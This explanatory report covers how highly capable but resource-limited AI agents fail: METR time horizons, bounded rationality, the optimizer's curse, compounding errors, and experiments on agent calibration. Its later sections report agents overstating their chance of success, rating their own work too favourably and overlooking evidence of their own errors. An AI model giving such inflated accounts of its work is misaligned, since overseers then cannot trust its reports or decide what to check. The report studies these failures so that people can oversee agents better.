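# How highly capable but limited AI agents fail, and how to oversee them

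## What it means for an agent to be highly capable and still limited

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take a series of actions to finish a task. A system that only answers questions is not an agent in this sense. When a user asks an agent to fix a faulty program, it reads the files, guesses the cause, edits some lines, runs the program, checks the result and repeats these steps if the program still fails. One complete attempt at a task is called a run.

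A bounded agent is one that outperforms people in many domains but has clear limits on compute, real-world experimentation, coordination or information. The strongest agents of late 2026 fit this definition. They have helped settle long-standing open problems in mathematics, but they can also promise results they won't deliver or act on facts that are months out of date. Such errors matter more as people give agents longer jobs, because an agent then makes many decisions before anyone checks its work.

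### How capable the agents are

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath mathematics test, which few mathematicians could pass, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar puzzle environments. The same model scored only 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which consists of ordinary computer work, and took roughly 40 minutes per task.

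METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found a similar unevenness in a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. METR (2026) tested it before its release and judged it substantially better than the earlier Fable 5.1 at tasks whose results can be checked. METR thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research and development, but was not certain.

METR is best known for a measure that puts capability into human units. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that an agent finishes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful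 times as each task's length. The agent then makes six independent runs at every task. Finally METR fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the time a human needs for a task, p(t) is the agent's chance of finishing it, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The horizon h is the task length at which the agent has a one-half chance of success, because the exponent is zero when t equals h. Requiring a higher chance of success limits the agent to shorter tasks. With β = 1, for illustration, an agent with a horizon of 40 hours would reach 80% success only on tasks of about 10 hours or less.

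The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the agent takes to do them. An agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a task that takes a person two hours in a fraction of that time. The measure also doesn't cover all intellectual work, because METR chose self-contained, well-specified tasks that can be scored automatically.

In the 2025 paper, leading models such as OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of around 110 minutes. By early 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) cited about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news outlet The Information, puts the latest value at about one human work week and names GPT-6 Astra among the models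 that reach it. It gives the current doubling time as roughly 3.6 months, down from the roughly seven months that the 2025 paper found for the period since 2019.

The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than any single value, including a work week. Cotra's 12-hour estimate had a wide 95% confidence interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few tasks were long enough to challenge the model. METR's January 2026 task suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only 5 of them and used estimates for the rest. Faisal notes that human times in the November suite are also mostly estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the January-era analysis with the uncertainty in human times included. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people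 would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The same proportional increase in an AI's time horizon can represent different amounts of progress, depending on where it starts. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recomputed the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to linear elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

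The larger doubt is whether the estimates hold for work outside the test suite. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates extrapolated from METR's data with figures OpenAI and Google published about their internal AI use. At 80% success, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon on real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. Naam is a critic of these forecasts, and the exact ratios depend on his extrapolation, but shorter horizons on real work are consistent with METR's own finding that agents do worse on messier tasks.

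### The four limits

Compute is the processing an agent can use on a task, which limits how many steps it can reason through and how much text it can consider at once. A person choosing a mortgage in a lunch break faces the same limit. Every offer is public, but she only has time to compare three before signing. METR's tests cap the time and tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) for each run, and staff check afterwards whether the model had enough tokens.

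Real-world experimentation means trying something and seeing what happens. A gardener who wants to know which of two soils suits her tomatoes gets one answer a summer, and a late frost may spoil it. Software is unusually easy to experiment with, since a program often runs in seconds and a programmer can see at once whether it works. This helps explain where AI has advanced fastest. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, has driven gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

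Coordination is how several agents, or agents and people, share what they know and divide a task without gaps or collisions. Two housemates who each assume that the other has bought milk end up with none, though either could have bought it. Some work needs little coordination. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task in METR's sense, because a manager could give them to a thousand workers who never speak to one another. Debugging a large system needs more coordination, because every repair exposes further faults and whoever takes over has to know which repairs came before.

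An agent's information is the set of facts it can reach. A house buyer does not know the lowest price the seller would take, however well he reasons. Agents often lack ordinary facts, such as why a team chose an odd file format or which customer nobody should email this week. METR suggests reading its two-hour tasks as what a new hire could do in two hours, because someone who knows the project already knows much of the answer.

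### Which limits more compute can relax

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave an early statement of this idea in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He listed five things that limit a very intelligent system even when intelligence is plentiful. The first is the speed of the outside world, since cells divide and machines move only so fast. The second is the need for data. In particle physics, for example, theorists have many ideas and too few measurements to choose among them. The third is complexity, since some systems are too chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead. The fourth is human constraints, such as laws, clinical trial rules and people's reluctance to change their habits. The fifth is physical laws, such as the speed of light.

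Most items on the list fall under experimentation and information, and physical laws also set a minimum on the resources computing requires. The list has no separate entry for coordination. Amodei imagined millions of copies of a model that could work together much as people do, and counted this among the system's strengths.

More compute directly relaxes the compute limit, because the agent can reason for longer, check its answer a second time or follow several approaches at once. More compute only partly helps with experimentation. An agent can simulate a process it understands well, or pick the one test that best separates two explanations, but a trial that measures survival after five years still takes five years. More compute also only partly helps with private facts. A clever buyer may guess something from how long a house has been on the market, but an agent can't work out with certainty,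 by reasoning alone, that a patient has stopped taking her tablets without telling anyone.

Chaotic systems show how quickly the returns to better prediction can shrink. Suppose a small error ε in the starting measurements grows over time as ε·exp(λt), and the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches Δ. The forecast then lasts for

T = (1/λ) · ln(Δ/ε)

Each halving of the starting error extends the forecast by the same amount of time, ln 2/λ, where λ is the exponential growth rate of the error. If errors double every two days, measurements a thousand times as precise add about twenty days. Extra compute can't add even those twenty days unless the measurements also improve.

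Coordination can get worse when the owner uses extra compute to run more agents. Among n agents, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs that may need to agree, which is 45 pairs for ten agents and 4,950 for a hundred. With a good division of labour, most pairs don't need to coordinate, but somebody has to design it and the task has to allow it.

Amodei added that limits that are fixed in the short run may loosen in the long run, for instance when researchers find a way to replace a slow animal experiment with a quick one in a dish. It is also hard to justify confidence that a bottleneck has no way round it, because nobody has yet put more intellectual work into one than a whole civilisation has. This matters for research programmes that run for years, but much less for a single run, which has to finish with the instruments and facts already available.

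### Neither weak nor unlimited

A weak agent fails because it lacks skill, while a bounded agent fails because it lacks a resource such as time or information. One way to tell them apart is to supply the missing resource. If longer reasoning, another experiment or a missing document turns the failure into a success, the agent failed because of a limit. For example, a strong negotiator who learns the seller's lowest price will strike a better deal, but a poor one may still negotiate badly.

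Test results often don't show why a capable agent falls short. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real work tasks from the research institute Epoch AI. None met the institute's standard for employees, not even the two models that lead its index of general capability. Either missing knowledge of how the institute works or poor judgment could explain this result. Newsroom America also reports that models were weaker at judgment than at coding in METR's tests. Repeating the tasks with a much fuller briefing would help separate the two causes.

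At the other extreme is an imagined agent without practical limits, a familiar figure in speculation about superintelligence. It considers every option at no cost and draws sweeping conclusions from a glance. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, an essay by a pseudonymous computer scientist who did AI research at Amazon and Google Brain, objects to stories in which such a system makes impossible inferences from almost no data. Probability theory supports the objection. When an agent weighs two hypotheses H₁ and H₂ after seeing data D, the rule for updating is

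P(H₁|D) / P(H₂|D) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(D|H₁) / P(D|H₂)]

If both hypotheses predict the data equally well, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. Even an agent with infinite compute would get the same answer. To tell the hypotheses apart, it needs an observation to which they assign different probabilities, and getting one may require an experiment or information that someone else has.

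### The failures and the terms for them

Calibration is how well stated probabilities match actual frequencies. An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on about 70% of the tasks it gives a 70% chance of success, and likewise at every other level. Overconfidence is the amount by which its predicted success rate exceeds its actual rate.

Discrimination is how well an agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures, regardless of how confident the agent is on average. A common measure is the probability that a randomly chosen success had higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

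An agent can be well calibrated but discriminate poorly, or the reverse. METR found that GPT-5, with a horizon of a little over two hours, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near that length, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. An agent with that record that gave every task a 50% chance of success would be about right on average, but it wouldn't discriminate at all, so its predictions wouldn't help its user decide which tasks to check. A different agent might succeed on half its tasks, after predicting a 90% chance of success on each of those and 70% on each of the others. It would discriminate perfectly but be overconfident by 30 percentage points, because its average prediction would be 80% and its success rate 50%.

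A world model is what an agent assumes about its surroundings and how they respond to its actions. For example, an agent about to clear a database may assume that a backup exists and that the system can reverse a deletion. Either assumption may have been false from the start, or may have become false since the model's training data ended.

The table below pairs each failure with the limit that most plausibly caused it. Real failures often involve more than one limit. For example, an agent that orders too much stock may have had an old sales figure and too little compute to check it.

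| Failure | Example | Main limit behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | The agent gives itself a 90% chance on tasks that it finishes half the time | Information, here about its own record |
| Outdated or false world model | It writes code for a version of a service that the provider has withdrawn | Information |
| Misjudged budgets | It spends most of its reasoning on the first step and rushes the last | Compute |
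| Poor choice of experiments | It runs a costly test that both rival explanations would pass | Real-world experimentation |
| Failed coordination | Two agents edit the same file and each undoes the other's changes | Coordination |
| Inconsistent behaviour | It finishes a task in one run and fails the same task in the next | Compute, when it follows one line of reasoning without checking others |

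## Theory: what limits on thinking and information predict

Some of the failures in the table above are not unique to AI. Economists and computer scientists have long studied decision-makers with too little time or information, and their results explain why a very capable agent can still be overconfident or misjudge how long to think.

### From the best action to the best program

In the classical theory of rational choice, an agent picks the action with the highest expected utility:

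a* = argmax over a of Σ u(o) · p(o|a)

Here u(o) is how good the outcome o is, and p(o|a) is the probability of that outcome after action a. An agent can follow this rule without knowing everything, because the probabilities represent its uncertainty. But it has to weigh every action and every outcome, which takes time.

The economist Herbert Simon objected in the 1950s that real people and firms have neither the time nor the mental capacity for this. He called for a theory of bounded rationality, which is rational choice under such limits. *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) recounts that Simon thought it could be rational to satisfice, or take the first option that is good enough. A person selling a car might decide beforehand to accept the first offer above £5,000. She doesn't have to predict later offers, though she may miss a better one.

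Simon's work gave no general way to find the best use of limited time. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), supplied a definition. An agent is bounded-optimal if no other program that its machine could run would do better:

l* = argmax over l in L(M) of V(l, M, E)

M is the machine, L(M) is the set of programs it can run, and V(l, M, E) is how well program l performs on that machine in the environment E. We compare whole programs because they are what a designer controls. Russell and Subramanian mention a chess program that always finds the right move but takes 10⁵⁰ times too long, so it would run out of time and lose every game.

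A bounded-optimal agent can make mistakes that look careless. Suppose an agent has an hour to sort 1,000 customer messages. One program reads only the first two lines of each message, sorts all 1,000 and misfiles 50. Another reads each message in full before filing it, so it sorts only 600 but makes no mistakes. If a correctly filed message earns 1 point and a misfiled one loses L points, the quick program scores 950 − 50L and the careful one 600. The quick program scores higher as long as L is less than 7. So one avoidable error is poor evidence of a bad program. Judging the program fairly requires the error rate over all the agent's tasks and the harm each error does.

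Lieder and Griffiths applied this standard to people under the name resource rationality. They specify the mind's limits, work out the best use of the mind within them, and compare the result with what people do. Psychologists often attribute the dozens of biases they have recorded in human judgment to the mind being limited. Lieder and Griffiths find this explanation too loose, because a limited mind could think in countless ways, good and bad.

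For an AI agent, the same comparison would separate errors that better training could remove from those that only more compute or information could remove. We can't assume that training has found the best program, so we can't attribute every error to the agent's limits.

### When further thinking is worth its cost

An agent that can vary how long it reasons needs a rule for stopping. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave one in 1991, called the value of computation. It is the expected improvement in the decision from further reasoning, minus the cost of that reasoning. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) writes the version for a single step as

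E[V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ) | sₜ] − κ

where sₜ is the agent's state after t units of reasoning, V is the value of that state and κ is the cost of one more unit. The agent should continue while the value of computation is positive. Further thinking has no value if it can't change what the agent does.

A small example shows how hard this rule is to apply. An agent can repair a fault with a familiar method that works half the time, or with a new method whose success rate is equally likely to be one third or two thirds. A successful repair is worth 1. Before choosing, the agent can simulate the new method, but each simulation subtracts 0.005 from its payoff. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) analyses a problem with these probabilities.

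Without simulation, the agent expects 0.5 from either method. After one successful simulation it expects 5/9 from the new method, and after one failed simulation it can fall back on the familiar one and still expect 0.5. The average of 5/9 and 0.5 is 0.528, so the first simulation raises the expected value by about 0.028, well above the penalty for running it.

Suppose that simulation succeeds. Running one more now looks worthless, because a success would confirm the choice and a failure would only bring the methods back to a tie. But two failures in a row would favour the familiar method, and the chance of discovering this is worth about 0.012, more than the 0.01 penalty for running two simulations. An agent that looks only one step ahead therefore stops too early. Hay and colleagues proved that the one-step rule never continues computing when the best policy would stop, so stopping too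 early is the only stopping error it can make.

They also proved an upper limit on how much reasoning is worthwhile. On average, the best policy performs no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by the cost of each computation. In the example, knowing the new method's success rate for certain would be worth 1/12, so the best policy averages at most about 17 simulations. A single case can take more if successes and failures keep cancelling out.

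To apply the rule exactly, an agent would have to predict the results of reasoning it hasn't done yet, and making that prediction also uses compute. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) describes the resulting regress, in which finding the best sequence of computations is a problem that needs another level of reasoning. Russell and Subramanian note that finding that sequence is often harder than making the original decision.

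Real agents therefore rely on rough rules, which can err in either direction. *MetaCtrl* (2026) defines overthinking as continuing to reason after the benefit no longer justifies the effort, and underthinking as stopping while more reasoning would still be worthwhile. Experiments on budgets have measured both. Some deliberate planning of effort seems worthwhile. In *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026), agents that explicitly decided which work was worth doing got better results in every matched comparison at the main budget settings, across four benchmarks and three frontier models.

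### The optimizer's curse

An agent that stops thinking at the right moment may still overestimate the option it has chosen. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that when a decision-maker picks the option with the highest estimated value, that option turns out worse than its estimate on average, even if each estimate is unbiased on its own.

The proof is short. Let option i have true value μᵢ and estimate Xᵢ = μᵢ + εᵢ, where the error εᵢ averages zero, and let i* be the option with the highest estimate. The highest estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option, which averages out at that option's true value. The truly best option is in turn worth at least as much as the one the agent picked. Hence

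E[Xᵢ*] ≥ max μᵢ ≥ E[μᵢ*]

The expected disappointment is the average amount by which the chosen option's estimated value exceeds its true value. Overestimated options are more likely to rank first, so even if errors average zero before selection, the chosen option's error does not.

The size of the effect is easiest to calculate when every option is worth exactly 0 and each estimate has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of N independent estimates stays below x with probability Φ(x)ᴺ, where Φ(x) is the probability that one estimate does. Averaging over that distribution gives these values:

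| Options compared | True value of the winner | Average estimate of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 0 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 3.24 |

If the noise has standard deviation σ, all the estimates in the last column are multiplied by σ. If an agent uses extra compute to generate 100 plans instead of 10 but learns nothing more about each plan, the only effect is that it overestimates the one it picks by more. Better information reduces the overestimate, and halving the noise halves it.

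The same calculation applies when several agents judge one plan and their owner follows the most optimistic judgment. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) describes ten bidders for the same item, one of whom knows its exact value. That bidder wins only if all nine others underestimate it, which happens about once in 500 auctions.

Options of equal value are an extreme case. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives figures for three options whose true values are evenly spaced. The expected disappointment falls from 0.85 when the values are equal to 0.54 when neighbours are one standard deviation of noise apart, and to 0.07 when they are three apart. The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of an error in the simulation.

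With a gap of one, the decision-maker picks the truly best option 73% of the time, so the curse is compatible with good choices, as *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, points out. Picking the option with the highest estimate may be the right decision, but the decision-maker shouldn't expect the result to be as good as the estimate.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured the effect in AI systems that revise themselves. Small language models rewrote their own instructions, four versions at a time, and kept a version if it scored better on a fixed set of problems. With 16 problems in the set, the final version's score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than its accuracy on unseen problems. With 256 problems, it was 1 to 5 points higher. After the first rewrite, most new versions made performance worse,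 so many of the apparent gains came from noise.

### Shrinking estimates, and the trouble with a wrong prior

Smith and Winkler proposed a Bayesian remedy, which they described as disciplined skepticism. Before looking at any estimates, the agent states what such options are usually worth. This prior might be a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation τ. The agent then replaces each estimate X by

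m + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] · (X − m)

This formula moves every estimate towards m, and moves it further when the noise σ is larger. If m = 0 and τ = σ = 1, an estimate of 2.5 becomes 1.25. The adjusted estimate is the average true value of all options that would produce the original estimate. Ranking first doesn't change that average, so if the prior is correct, the winner's adjusted estimate is right on average, however many options the agent considered.

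Shrinking can also change which option ranks first. With the same prior, an estimate of 3 with a noise of 2 shrinks to 0.6, while an estimate of 2 with a noise of 0.5 shrinks only to 1.6. The agent should prefer the second option, whose estimate was lower but more reliable.

How well this adjustment works depends on the prior. In the table, every option is worth 0, so the correct τ is 0, which shrinks every estimate to 0. An agent that assumes τ = 1 removes only half the error and still expects 1.25 from the best-looking of 100 options. If it also believes that the options average 1, it expects about 1.75. A prior can also shrink estimates too much. With τ² = 0.1 and σ = 1, an estimate of 3 for an option that is really worth 3 shrinks to about 0.27, so the agent may pass over a real discovery.

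An agent can't discover that its prior is wrong by reasoning for longer. It needs a record of how earlier options turned out in similar cases. Hu and Tang used a prior from a separate pilot to predict how much the gains from the first accepted rewrites would be overstated. With 16 problems, they predicted an average of 9.0 points and observed 9.1. In one setting, though, they predicted 5.9 and observed 1.9, and in another they predicted 7.0 and observed 12.9. These results show how a prior that is accurate on average can be wrong for a particular case, though each of these settings had only four to six accepted rewrites.

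Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, warn of a similar problem when analysts judge a policy by the predictions of a model fitted to data. An agent that uses its own world model to judge its plans is in much the same position. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, found that language models overestimated the success of plans when the models didn't know what other actors would do.

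### How small errors add up

A well-chosen plan can still fail in execution. If a task has N steps, each step succeeds with probability p, the steps are independent and a single error ruins the task, the chance of success is

P(success) = pᴺ

At 99% reliability per step, an agent finishes a 100-step task with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 99.9%, the probability rises to 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%, even though the two agents would look almost identical on a one-step test.

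Solving the formula for N shows that an agent can manage ln s / ln p steps at a required success rate s. At a success rate of one half, the less reliable agent manages 69 steps and the more reliable one 693. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this relationship to argue that ever smaller gains in step accuracy can still produce exponential growth in the length of tasks that models complete.

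Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to METR's time horizons. He assumed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human. The 50% time horizon is then a half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The assumption also implies that the 80% time horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. METR's figure for the best AI model at the time was 0.25, which Ord considered close given the noise.

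The formula treats every error as fatal, but an agent that notices a mistake can often repair it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a model in which a run is clean, contaminated by an error or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing. Without recovery, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If the agent has a 25% chance per step of repairing a contaminated run, about 60% survive, even though a clean run still has a 3% chance per step of becoming contaminated.

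To recover from an error, an agent has to act on signs that something is wrong. Wang and colleagues also had a language model read the transcripts of 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems. 72% of the transcripts contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The sample includes only failed runs, so it can't show how often agents recover.

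Dependence between steps can push success above or below the simple prediction. Suppose all 100 steps need the same skill, which the agent either has or lacks for a given task. A 99% success rate per step then means a 99% success rate for the whole task, because the failures all fall in the same few runs. An early mistake can also make later ones more likely, for example when an agent misreads a file and builds on the error. This lowers the success rate for the whole task only if the agent could have recovered from the first mistake.

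Two sets of measurements fit the second pattern. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) extrapolated from one model's results on short tasks and predicted 33.0% success on long tasks if errors were independent, but the model achieved 22.2%. Harder steps late in a task could explain part of either result. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, therefore treats independent compounding as a useful null model, not an established law.

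### Questions that need an experiment

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord withdraws his earlier claim of a constant failure rate and accepts a later analysis in which the rate falls as a task proceeds. This would be encouraging if it meant that agents become more reliable as they work, but the same data also fit a more mundane explanation.

If half of all tasks are easy, with a 5% chance of failure in every hour, and half are hard, with a 50% chance, the average failure rate in the first hour is 27.5%. By the fifth hour, most of the hard tasks have already failed, so the remaining tasks are mainly easy ones and the average is about 8%. The average falls even though the rate within each task stays constant. Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that if METR's curve has a slope β below 1, falling, constant and rising failure rates within a task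 can all produce exactly the same curve. Testing more tasks would measure the curve more precisely but would not show which of these patterns produced it.

Repeated runs of the same tasks can help, but the result still depends on the assumption that the first steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps in a short one. Zhao tested this by changing the length directly. In four experiments with two openly available models, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the shared first steps every time. The longer lists the models had to consult accounted for the largest part of the effect.

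Causal questions often have this form. An agent might read a company's logs and find that 10% of the servers that restart every night crashed last month, against 30% of the rest. Restarting may prevent crashes, or it may do nothing and the administrators may have switched it on only for newer servers, which crash less anyway. If the logs don't record age, every entry is equally probable under both explanations, so by the updating rule given earlier, no amount of reasoning about the logs can change the odds.

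The agent has measured P(crash | restart), the crash rate among servers that happened to restart. It needs P(crash | do(restart)), the crash rate if someone restarted servers regardless of their age. The two can differ when a hidden factor influences both the action and the outcome. Restarting only a randomly chosen half of the servers would show whether restarts reduce crashes. If they do, that half will crash less than the other, and if only age matters, both halves will crash at about the same rate.

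Some causal questions can be answered without a new experiment. If the logs did record age, and some newer servers had never restarted, the agent could compare servers of the same age that had and hadn't restarted. A power fault that disabled restarts on an arbitrary set of servers would serve as an accidental experiment. A more capable agent is better at spotting such opportunities, and at designing a test that needs few resources when there are none. But if the available facts fit two explanations equally well, a more capable agent should be less willing to choose between them. An agent that picks one and reports it with 95% confidence is overconfident, even if it turns out to be right.

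How much an agent's thinking helps is also a causal question. Agents reason longer on hard problems and also fail them more often, so longer reasoning may be correlated with wrong answers in transcripts even if it helps. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* proposes assigning reasoning budgets at random while holding the model and the problem fixed.

### From kinds of error to rates of error

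Theory can predict which errors to expect from a bounded agent and which changes should reduce them. It can't predict how often the errors occur, because the formulas contain quantities that someone has to measure. The size of the optimizer's curse depends on how noisy an agent's estimates are and how many options it actually compares. Success on a long task depends heavily on the recovery rate, and the value Wang and colleagues used was only illustrative. Training may also have taught an agent to discount its best-looking plan or to check its work, so a predicted error may rarely appear.

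Explaining behaviour after the fact is much easier than predicting it. Almost any decision to stop thinking looks optimal if the analyst can choose afterwards how heavily to penalise computation. A fair test has to fix the agent's limits and this penalty first, then compare the predictions with what happens.

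## Experiments on overconfidence: do agents know when they will fail?

An agent's prediction of its own success is easy to check on coding tasks, because automatic tests show whether the program works. Several groups have used such tasks to compare what agents predict with what they achieve. Others have studied what agents report at the end of a task, and how often models answer questions they don't know the answer to.

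### Estimates before, during and after a task

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real software projects. The changes average 107 lines across about four files, and a run can take up to about 15 minutes. A second agent running the same model then estimated the probability of success. Because the same model filled both roles, differences between the estimates came from what the second agent could see rather than its skill.

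Before the work, the second agent could read the task and the code but couldn't run anything. During the work, it saw the partial transcript after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. Afterwards, it saw the finished change but no test results. In a final condition, it saw the same finished change but was told to look for bugs before giving a probability.

| Model | Actual success | Predicted before | Predicted after | Predicted after looking for bugs |
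|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

After the agents finished the work, their overconfidence ranged from 34 percentage points for Claude to 55 for Gemini. They were also more often overconfident about tasks they failed than underconfident about tasks they solved. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while 11% of the estimates for solved tasks were below 30%.

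The agents were barely more confident on the tasks they solved than on the tasks they failed, which makes their overconfidence a bigger problem. Discrimination, or how well confidence separates solved tasks from failed ones, was 0.58 for GPT, 0.51 for Gemini and 0.55 for Claude after the work, where 0.5 is chance. Before the work it was slightly higher, at 0.62, 0.53 and 0.64, although the agents had less to go on. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution distracts the agent from how hard the task is. When asked to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser, for example, an agent first gave a 45% chance of success, because the solution depended on an exact name it would have to know without looking it up. After seeing the finished code it raised this to 82%, but the code failed.

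The samples are too small to establish that the earlier estimates were better. Each model solved between 22 and 35 tasks, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide. GPT's interval for discrimination was 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 after it. Claude's was 0.49 to 0.78 before and 0.42 to 0.67 after. All three models changed in the same direction, but this would happen by chance one time in four.

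Average confidence fell between the first and last checkpoints, from 58% to 17% for Claude, from 67% to 47% for GPT and from 87% to 67% for Gemini. Claude's final figure was 10 points below its actual success rate. Confidence fell about as much in successful runs as in failed ones, so the drop doesn't show that the agents had noticed they were in trouble. Claude's confidence fell slightly more when it succeeded, by 46 points against 38 in the failures. Stopping Claude's runs whenever its confidence dropped would have ended good runs as readily as bad ones. Gemini is a partial exception, since its discrimination rose from 0.49 to 0.64 between the first and last checkpoints.

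### What a search for bugs adds

Asking the reviewer to find bugs lowered the average estimate by 12 to 15 percentage points. In one case, an agent added a single line to make a library website show a new identifier, but the fix failed. The ordinary reviewer had given it an 85% chance of being correct. The bug-hunting reviewer gave it 25%, after noticing that a later function would still leave the identifier out.

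A lower average estimate isn't by itself evidence of better judgment. If an agent solves a third of its tasks but predicts an average success rate of 73%, taking 12 points off every estimate improves its calibration even if the reviewer has learned nothing about any particular solution. The order of the estimates stays the same, so discrimination, meaning how well they separate successes from failures, doesn't improve. If the reviewer is finding real faults, its estimates should fall further for solutions that fail than for those that work.

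For GPT, confidence estimates fell by 11 points on working solutions and 12 on failed ones, so the instruction lowered the reviewer's confidence without helping it tell the two apart. The estimates fell by 5 and 18 points for Gemini, and by 8 and 16 for Claude. Discrimination rose from 0.51 to 0.57 for Gemini and from 0.55 to 0.64 for Claude, but fell from 0.58 to 0.55 for GPT. The search may therefore have added information for Gemini and Claude. The evidence is weak because, with no real effect, chance would produce differences this large about 18% of the time for Gemini and 9% for Claude.

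For GPT, a statistical correction worked better than the bug search. Kaddour and colleagues fitted a curve that converts stated confidence into actual success rates. It cut the average gap between confidence and success rate from 0.42 to 0.01, whereas the bug search cut it only to 0.30. The correction needs a record of past results, and the user mostly learns from it that GPT solves about a third of such tasks. It can't improve the ranking of tasks by their chance of success, so it is of limited use for deciding which ones a person should review.

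Asking several models doesn't solve the problem either, because agreement between models with the same bias is poor evidence. Before the work began, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. When the models reviewed solutions for bugs, they agreed on just 44% of tasks and were right in 38% of those cases. Favouritism towards their own work doesn't fully explain the bias. In a test on 25 tasks, GPT rated its own solutions 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini also rated GPT's solutions 19 points higher than its own.

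### When failure costs money

An agent's poor estimates of its own chance of success do most harm when it acts on them. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) began by measuring the estimates alone. They gave Llama, GPT and Claude models 1,140 short Python tasks, asked each model how likely it was to solve each task in one attempt, and separately had it attempt the task. Every model predicted more successes than it achieved, even though the prompt warned that a failure would be a very serious mistake. Most were still better than chance at telling which tasks they would solve.

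Barkan and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning for this experiment, because a model could have solved the task in its hidden reasoning before predicting whether it would succeed. The results therefore describe models without their usual reasoning.

In the second experiment, each model received nine job offers in a row. A correct solution earned $1, a wrong one cost $1, and the model could decline any offer. The model could solve half of the tasks, so it would earn nothing on average if it accepted every offer, and 50 cents per offer if it accepted only the tasks it could solve. It learned the result of each job it accepted and could still see all earlier results.

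Only some models used this experience. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the time, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and earned roughly nothing. Every model's average prediction stayed above 50% to the end.

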